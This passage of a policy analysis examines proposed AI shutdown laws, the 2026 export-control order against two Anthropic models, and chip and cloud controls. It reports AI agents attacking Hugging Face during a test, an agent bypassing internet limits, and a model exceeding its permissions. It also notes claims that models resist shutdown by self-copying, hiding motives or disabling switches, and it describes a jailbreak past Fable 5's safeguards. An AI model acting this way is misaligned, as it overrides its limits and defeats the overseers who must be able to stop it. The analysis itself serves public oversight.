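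Preserving the weights lets officials reverse the shutdown if they turn out to be wrong, and lets investigators study the model that misbehaved. But the dangerous weights still exist, and somebody has to guard them. The bill sets no specific security standard for weights under an order.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia within 60 days of the order. Requiring the company to obey during a challenge is sensible, because otherwise it could keep a dangerous system running simply by filing one. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order, no test for lifting it and no deadline for the court, so a company could lose months of business to a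 mistaken order. An order that lapsed after, say, two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence would take effect just as fast and be much less open to abuse.

Companies that violate the bill's standing requirements face fines of up to $2 million a day, and those that violate its emergency provisions face fines of up to $20 million a day. In either case, the Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The $20 million maximum is nearly fifteen times the daily revenue from the model for a company that earns $500 million a year from it, but about 15% of daily revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year. Against a company of that size, the Secretary's power to refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for relief, is more useful than the fines.

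The slowest part of the process comes before the order, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI identified them as the likely culprits on 20 July, according to its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Under the bill, a report on an incident with those dates would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. Officials could act sooner if they heard about an incident another way. Hugging Face announced this one publicly on 16 July, but officials could not have learned from the announcement which developer to contact.

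### Why the order would not stop a dangerous training run

Almost every part of the bill fits training runs poorly. The developer of an unfinished model doesn't offer it to anyone or earn anything from it. The listed powers concern inference and users, and the bill never mentions stopping training, though the Secretary might argue that "shut down such technology" includes ending a run. An incident must also have already occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.) If a company's tests showed that its next model could run a devastating cyberattack, the Secretary could not order the company to stop on the basis of those tests.

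The exclusion for tests has a sensible purpose, since developers ought to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory and would do so less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, the incident behind the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The article leaves open whether the bill would cover the breach.

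There is a decent argument that the bill would cover the episode despite its exclusion for testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that are breaking into another company's systems are no longer in one. One of the models involved was also already public, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that the whole episode was a structured test that went badly. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system affects anything outside the test.

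Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the Commerce Department's use of export law in June to restrict two Anthropic models. That order followed a report that researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards. Finding such a bypass may not count as a covered incident, so the bill might not have helped there either. Its sponsors have identified a real gap in the law, but the emergency power they drafted starts too late. It applies after a model has been released and something has gone wrong, while in both of their examples somebody noticed or caused the danger during testing.

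The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let officials act earlier, during training and before any harm. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That would be far harder to prove than that a system had hidden something from its monitors. The two powers would complement each other quite well, since an agent that quietly deceived its overseers might justify an order only under Lieu's bill, and a frightening test result only under the FRONTIER Act.

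### The bills' prospects

Neither bill has become law. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Obernolte and Trahan's bill, introduced the same day in July, as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking that bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

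Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act takes a simpler approach. It would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it, so it would not address a company that could stop its model but chose not to. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

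Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but President Trump has said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Based on the majorities Lau and colleagues give (at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate), Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. An override isn't hopeless, because Giella counts AI among the few subjects with support in both parties, but a federal shutdown power during 2027 probably depends on Trump changing his mind, either on his own or because of another incident.

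### Powers in Europe, California and Britain

Article 93 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, take steps to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk to the Union. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's original timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

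The Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident, which is a clear advantage over Lieu's bill, and its fines grow with the size of the company. But its procedure is poorly suited to emergencies, because evaluating a model takes time and the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. The provider can use that dialogue to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This could work for a model whose safeguards prove weak, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that was already spreading. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so like Lieu's bill it gives officials little power over a training run. And a company that withdraws a model from the European market can continue to run it elsewhere.

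California is trying to create a faster mechanism. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, CalMatters reported. The recommendations for an emergency shutdown power followed on 16 November. Unlike Lieu's federal bill, they would let officials act on a danger as well as on a past incident. They would also require officials to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, whereas Lieu's bill has no rule for ending one. But an executive order to agencies cannot give the state a new power to shut down private companies' models, so the legislature would have to create it. A federal law could also limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations in areas such as incident reporting, though Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's revised outline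 would keep state laws that are more protective.

In September 2026 the British government rejected an amendment, proposed by parliamentarians, for a power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The government argued that a domestic switch would not affect models abroad. That is true, but it is a poor reason to have no way of stopping a model that runs in Britain, just as unsafe chemical plants in other countries are a poor reason to give up the power to close unsafe British ones. A stronger objection is that most frontier models run abroad, so ministers might get more safety from an agreement with Washington than from a domestic switch they would rarely use.

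### What the companies stopped in 2026

Developers stopped a good deal of their own work in 2026 without any such order.

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (reward-based post-training) for two weeks, according to Axios and *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model. The pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, applied to training intended to prepare its latest models for deployment. The company also held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

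In September, OpenAI went further and promised to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and it set no end date. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

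These episodes show that frontier developers can stop, and that a company will sometimes do so without being forced. Two developers stopped, and OpenAI's pause covered some of its most valuable work.

OpenAI took a week after the end of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents had carried it out. During that week, it had complete control over the systems responsible but no reason to use it. A legal duty to maintain a kill switch or a faster switch would have made no difference. Better monitoring would have helped, as would a channel through which a victim could ask every large developer at once whether the attacker was theirs.

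The public can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it has stopped a training run or continued something similar under another name. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, published reports on the July attack, but investigating an incident does not confirm that a pause is in force. No American law required OpenAI or Anthropic to let an outsider confirm that they had paused.

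Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could confirm that a company had paused. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, dismissed the idea, comparing it to asking cult members to report objectively on their cult, according to The Indian Express. His objection is fair when evaluators' access depends on staying friendly with the company. It applies less to government inspectors with a legal right to be there, which the audit provision in Lieu's bill would give them. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September also relies on internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains.

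### The argument over mandatory powers

Supporters of a mandatory power mostly argue from the fact that a company can change its mind. The firms that paused in August and September chose what to pause and when to resume. A company with less money, or one whose rival was about to release a better model, might have chosen differently. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why technology bosses can't police themselves. Her example was about chip exports, so it's only loosely relevant, but her general point about incentives is sound. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that frontier developers may need to be required to have a way of shutting AI systems off.

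A second argument for a purpose-built power is that governments will intervene in an emergency whether or not they have a suitable law. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. A purpose-built power at least comes with a definition of an incident, a requirement of proportionality and a route to court. People who worry about government overreach have as much reason to want these safeguards as people who worry about AI.

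Some supporters go further and say that a shutdown requirement would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, when Lieu introduced the bill. This is partly right. Customers may well trust a model more if somebody can stop it, but they will trust it less if they think an official might switch it off while they are using it.

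Paul raised the main practical objection by asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill wouldn't require that, because a small medical application doesn't meet its thresholds. But the application may depend on a model that does, and would then stop working when the model is shut down. The bill is weakly drafted on this point. The Secretary must consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. An actual order must be proportionate to the *incident*, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the Secretary to weigh what the shutdown would do to hospitals or payment systems. That requirement would be easy to add, though requiring important users to have a backup would be more useful, if harder.

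Others doubt that the switch would work when it was needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. That would make a developer's switch inadequate for the worst cases. It could still be useful, since most incidents will involve much less capable systems, and requiring regular tests of the switch would reveal some of the resistance early. The bill does treat interference with a shutdown as a covered incident, but if the interference has succeeded, ordering the same developer to use the same switch won't achieve much.

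McGraw thinks talk of models "escaping" disguises ordinary bad engineering, and that the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI built a poor test environment. He would have regulators require companies to disclose how they design, train and test their models, but not dictate what they may build. Even if he is right about the cause, a badly engineered system that is attacking a hospital still has to be stopped, just as a council can close a building with faulty wiring. Disclosure would make such emergencies rarer and easier for officials to recognise, but it would not stop one already under way.

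David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had a different complaint about the companies calling for a slowdown. He said they are at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. The autumn's pauses show that an individual company can do this, but it can't make its competitors pause too, and it may hesitate to fall behind them for a benefit that everyone shares. A government order could in principle bind all domestic developers at once, but each order under Lieu's bill would go only to the company "at issue" in a particular incident.

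The risk of political misuse deserves more attention than it gets. A government that can switch off a widely used AI service within hours can also threaten the company that owns it. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario loosely enough that a president who disliked a model's answers could look for an "unintended goal" to justify an order, and the company would have to obey before a court reviewed it. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, which protects trade secrets and security details but would make a bogus order harder for outsiders to expose. Congress could reduce this risk without slowing orders down by narrowing the definition, making orders expire unless a court extends them, and requiring the government to publish its reasons within a few days, with the sensitive parts blacked out.

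## Restricting access to models, cloud computing and chips

A government can also stop an AI system by cutting off access to the model itself, or to the rented computing power or chips needed to build or use it. In the United States, all three restrictions rest mainly on export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands, so it is an odd basis for an emergency power over an American company's product. But it already exists, unlike the powers in the bills before Congress, and in June 2026 it led to the worldwide withdrawal of two frontier models in a single evening.

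### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. He didn't explain why the requirement was necessary. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both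 models for every user, according to R Street, an American think tank. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear rules.

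Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

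Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It took 18 days to undo the shutdown, which had taken less than seven hours.

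### The disputed jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one that made Fable 5 identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

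*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic later tested that claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the findings are specific enough for others to check. If they are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away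 from attackers, because they could have used GPT-5.5 the same evening.

Officials may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company. Access by such a group would be a much better reason to restrict foreign access than a jailbreak that any American could also use.

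On 12 June, officials did not have the results of two weeks of testing. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the case for stopping the possible export first and settling the technical merits later. That is reasonable when a pause is short and does little harm, but this one met neither condition. By calling other developers over the weekend, officials might have learned whether those developers' models could do the same thing.

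Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. A scale like this would give officials a better basis for action than alarm, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

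### How a nationality rule shut out everyone

Lutnick restricted access by foreign nationals and never ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A network address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. The order covered a student from India living in Ohio but not an American on holiday in Paris.

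The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that restricting them could block access to a model for some of the researchers who might fix a dangerous fault in it.

Anthropic could probably have built a passport check in a few weeks, but not in one evening. Reddie suggests that the general shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it made the order's drawbacks visible to everyone. Still, few company lawyers would have recommended guessing who was American when the letter included criminal penalties.

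An export rule is poorly suited to preventing misuse. The order didn't cover American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. A much narrower measure finally resolved the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, but an older model answers them.

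### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce regularly sends chip exporters such letters about particular Chinese buyers, but had never before sent one that covered all foreigners.

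Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it is hard to see how that worry justifies requiring a licence for a programmer in Toronto.

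The larger doubt is whether giving foreigners access to Fable is an export at all. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A user abroad only sends questions and receives answers, and BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. For foreigners inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS's 2016 rule excluded merely potential access from that term. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

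The government has two possible replies. One is that access might gradually hand over the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

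Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that some of the models' answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. This is more convincing, but it would support an order to withhold only those answers from foreigners, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June but had dropped the suit by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). In November, Commerce deleted a Biden-era entry, the only one on its control list that covered the weights of advanced AI models. The next Secretary who wants to send such a letter will have no clearer authority than Lutnick had, and a company more willing to fight might not comply as quickly.

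### The effect on allies and other developers

The order made no exception for friendly countries. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion's developers in Canada lost their tools immediately and that the company called the harm "existential". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the British public lost access along with everyone else.

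Foreign defenders waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5. The exemption of 26 June restored it to American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls four days later, it was still coordinating with the government over access for its international partners. A hospital network in an allied country therefore lacked the best available tool for finding its own weaknesses, even though the jailbreak that started the affair concerned a different version of the model.

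The order also affected other developers. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration. OpenAI did so at the government's request, although it had received no letter itself, which shows that using an uncertain power against one company can influence others. If Washington can remove a model from their hospitals and ministries overnight, allied governments may find open-weight models that they can run themselves more attractive.

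### Structured access

Structured access means keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers and giving different users access to different capabilities. Anthropic did this with Fable and Mythos, and then with their successors. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

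Restricting access appeals to governments because it can limit a model's use without taking the model away from everyone. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June was essentially a list of names attached to a letter. It took two weeks to arrive, mostly because nobody had drawn up the list beforehand. If developers and officials agreed in advance which organisations needed a model for defence, and verified who they were, the same restriction could take effect within an hour without cutting those organisations off. The list could also include foreign organisations.

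Someone has to decide which users to approve, however, and large companies with Washington offices will find it easier to get approved than small ones. Reddie worries that such arrangements turn developers into gatekeepers with commercial interests, and OpenAI said in June that government approval of users should not become the long-term default. An approved user can also lose a password or misuse the model, so the developer still has to monitor how the model is used.

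Restricting a model to a vetted list of users is useful only until open models catch up, which has recently taken about four months. Defenders on the list can use that time to repair their systems before everyone has similar tools.

R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can count machines but not copies of software. That is right about published weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the servers it runs on, as Anthropic's evening shutdown demonstrated.

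### Checks on cloud customers

Anyone who can't buy enough chips can rent them from a cloud company. The company can close a customer's account in minutes, and its contract usually lets it do so for misuse, but knowing which account to close is harder. Two measures could help. Customer identification means establishing who a customer is and who owns it, as banks do. Compute reporting means telling the government about very large clusters or training runs. American governments have tried several versions of both since 2024, but most never took effect.

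| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by American cloud companies | Verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Commerce proposed this in January 2024 and seems never to have finalised it |
| Compute reporting | Developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP; owners report very large clusters | Commerce proposed this in September 2024 and seems never to have finalised it |
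| AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips, and controls on some model weights | Commerce published it in January 2025, never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bring remote use of controlled technology under export law | The House passed it in January 2026; it was still pending that summer |
| Data-centre rule | A licence for chips going to data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese and certain other companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

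President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the 2024 work on his first day back in office, so the duty now in force is the one in the last row. The Commerce Department aims to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

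BIS avoided the legal problem it had in June by requiring a licence to export the chips, because shipping processors to Malaysia is an export, while renting out computing may not be. An exporter needs a licence if the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, as Mint's *Nvidia chip row* explains. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

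The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's maximum speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a single data centre or across linked ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Running at 40% of their peak speed for a year, these chips would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations. Training a leading model takes far more, so the rule covers the projects that Washington most wants to prevent. But 10²⁵ operations is plenty for fine-tuning an existing model or running many copies of an agent.

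Enforcement is slow. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that doesn't comply risks losing future shipments, but the chips it has already installed keep running.

The bigger gap in an emergency is that none of the measures in the table would let an official order a cloud company to close an American customer's account. Treasury sanctions can cut off a foreign customer, and those against Russia already cover some cloud services, but they too are a tool of foreign policy. An identity check would also have missed the agent in the Brown scenario, because it worked through a real firm's billing account. Customer checks therefore need to go with some monitoring of what the machines are doing.

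### Chip licences, blacklists and chip-making machines

Exporters of the most advanced AI chips need a licence to send them to China, and BIS can refuse it, attach conditions or delay its decision. The restrictions have tightened and loosened with trade policy. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also covers sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The article also reports a dispute over whether those sales had always needed a licence.

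The November rule added licence requirements for five countries from which chips might be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from these requirements if the exporter files reports (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A separate requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved buyers.

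Once BIS puts a foreign organisation on its Entity List, suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. But a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with another name. To prevent this, BIS wrote its Affiliates Rule in 2025, which extends the licence requirement to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold. The rule counts only ownership, so a listed company could still buy through a firm whose board it controls, as long as listed parties own less than half the shares. The rule isn't in force, because the US suspended it as part of a trade truce with China.

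A country that can't buy chips may try to make them, so governments also restrict exports of the machinery. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell them to China. The United States restricted exports of other chip-making equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls in 2023. The United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology.

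Foreign chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule made that harder for designers without approved or authorised status. Broad controls are quick to write, but they affect friendly countries as well as rivals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which is not on the list of countries whose companies can qualify as authorised, and Canada had the same trouble in June.

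These tools take longer to have an effect the further they are from the finished model. Stopping a shipment of chips takes days, but it only affects the buyer once they need the extra capacity. An embargo on new chipmaking machines may take years to have an effect, because a fab can keep producing chips with the machines it already has. Withholding spare parts and engineers' visits works sooner, because the machines need regular maintenance.

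### An illustration: new chips and installed chips

Suppose a programme owns 100,000 chips and buys 10,000 more each month, while 1% of its chips fail or wear out. These figures are invented. Its stock next month is

0.99 × this month's stock + new chips.

Now another government cuts off its chip supply. The table compares three cases: purchases continue without an embargo, the embargo blocks every chip, or smugglers still deliver 2,000 chips a month.

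| Months | Normal purchases | No new chips | 2,000 smuggled a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 135,000 | 96,000 | 104,000 |
| 12 | 202,000 | 89,000 | 111,000 |
| 24 | 293,000 | 79,000 | 121,000 |

The embargo does not delay a training run that the programme has just started and that needs 60,000 chips for four months, because even a perfect embargo leaves the programme with 96,000 chips at the end of the run.

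If a programme devoted every chip to a next-generation training run that needs 3 million chip-months of work, it would finish in about 18 months with normal purchases and in nearly three years under a perfect embargo. The embargo therefore delays the largest projects most, and only those that are still some way off.

In this example, smuggling can keep the embargoed programme growing even if it supplies only a fifth of the chips the programme used to buy. Replacing failed chips takes 1,000 a month, so 2,000 smuggled chips a month still add to the total. The example leaves out improvements in chips and training methods. New chips are faster than old ones, so the programme falls further behind than its chip count shows. But better training methods, which customs controls cannot block, let it do more with the chips it has.

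### A moratorium on new chips

Some people who want a worldwide halt to AI development would stop all production of AI chips. Because the world has so few advanced fabs, inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could check what thousands of data centres are doing. There would also be no new chips to smuggle. A moratorium would apply to every country's programmes at once, whereas countries that impose an embargo remain free to advance their own.

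Like a perfect embargo, a moratorium would leave the programme in the example with 79,000 working chips after two years. Chips already in production would add to that total unless the fabs scrapped them. Scarcity would also make existing chips more valuable, which would increase the incentive to move them to hidden sites. A moratorium would therefore need a register of existing chips or a way to disable them remotely.

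A moratorium on making AI chips would be expensive, and much of the expense would fall on people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The same production lines make processors for phones, cars and scientific computing, so the rule would have to define "AI chip" narrowly enough to exempt those without encouraging designers to stay just below the threshold. A fab that stands idle for years may also lose its engineers and suppliers, which would make a moratorium slow to reverse. It would be useless against an AI agent that is already loose. It makes most sense as part of a long halt, when governments have already decided that they don't want much larger models.

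### Do the controls bind?

The best evidence that export controls limit China's access to advanced chips is its small share of the world's leading AI chips, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5%. The controls probably don't explain all of this, since American firms have also spent far more than anyone else. But Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips in south-east Asia, and smugglers have found customers, which suggests that the chips are hard to buy in China.

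Smuggling is evidence that the controls leak, as well as that chips are scarce. Mint reports allegations that intermediaries diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that is over 60,000 chips, which would add substantially to the programme in the example.

Enforcement has been uneven too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner that officials suspect of diverting chips, but the Commerce Department hadn't done so. The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026) reports that Trump suggested he had held back to avoid a major rift with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said.

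China can also make its own chips. Huawei designs AI processors, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them using older lithography machines than its foreign rivals have. They produce fewer chips, which are generally less capable, but each new American restriction gives them more customers. Controls may therefore delay Chinese AI development now but become somewhat less effective later, though nobody can say how quickly.

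None of this has kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. If Anthropic's results are right, Kimi K2.7 passed the same test as Fable 5 on the exploit that alarmed Washington. The test was easy, since Haiku passed it too, but the result illustrates that chip controls don't prevent a country from reaching a particular dangerous ability, even though they limit how many large models the country can train and how many people can use them. Prevention is especially difficult if someone has published open weights that already come close to that ability.

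China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for a suspension of the Chinese restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In November 2026 both sides extended the truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the new date for the US suspension but doesn't discuss what China offered in return.

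China separately extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Some of these metals go into semiconductors. If China responded to an American embargo in an AI emergency by reinstating the ban, American chipmakers could lose some of their raw materials within weeks.

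Beijing gave up something valuable to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended, so it presumably expected the rule to hurt. But Washington was willing to trade the rule away. A safety measure that also serves as a bargaining chip may not be available when officials need it, and the other side may not believe it is being used for safety.

### Who holds the chokepoints

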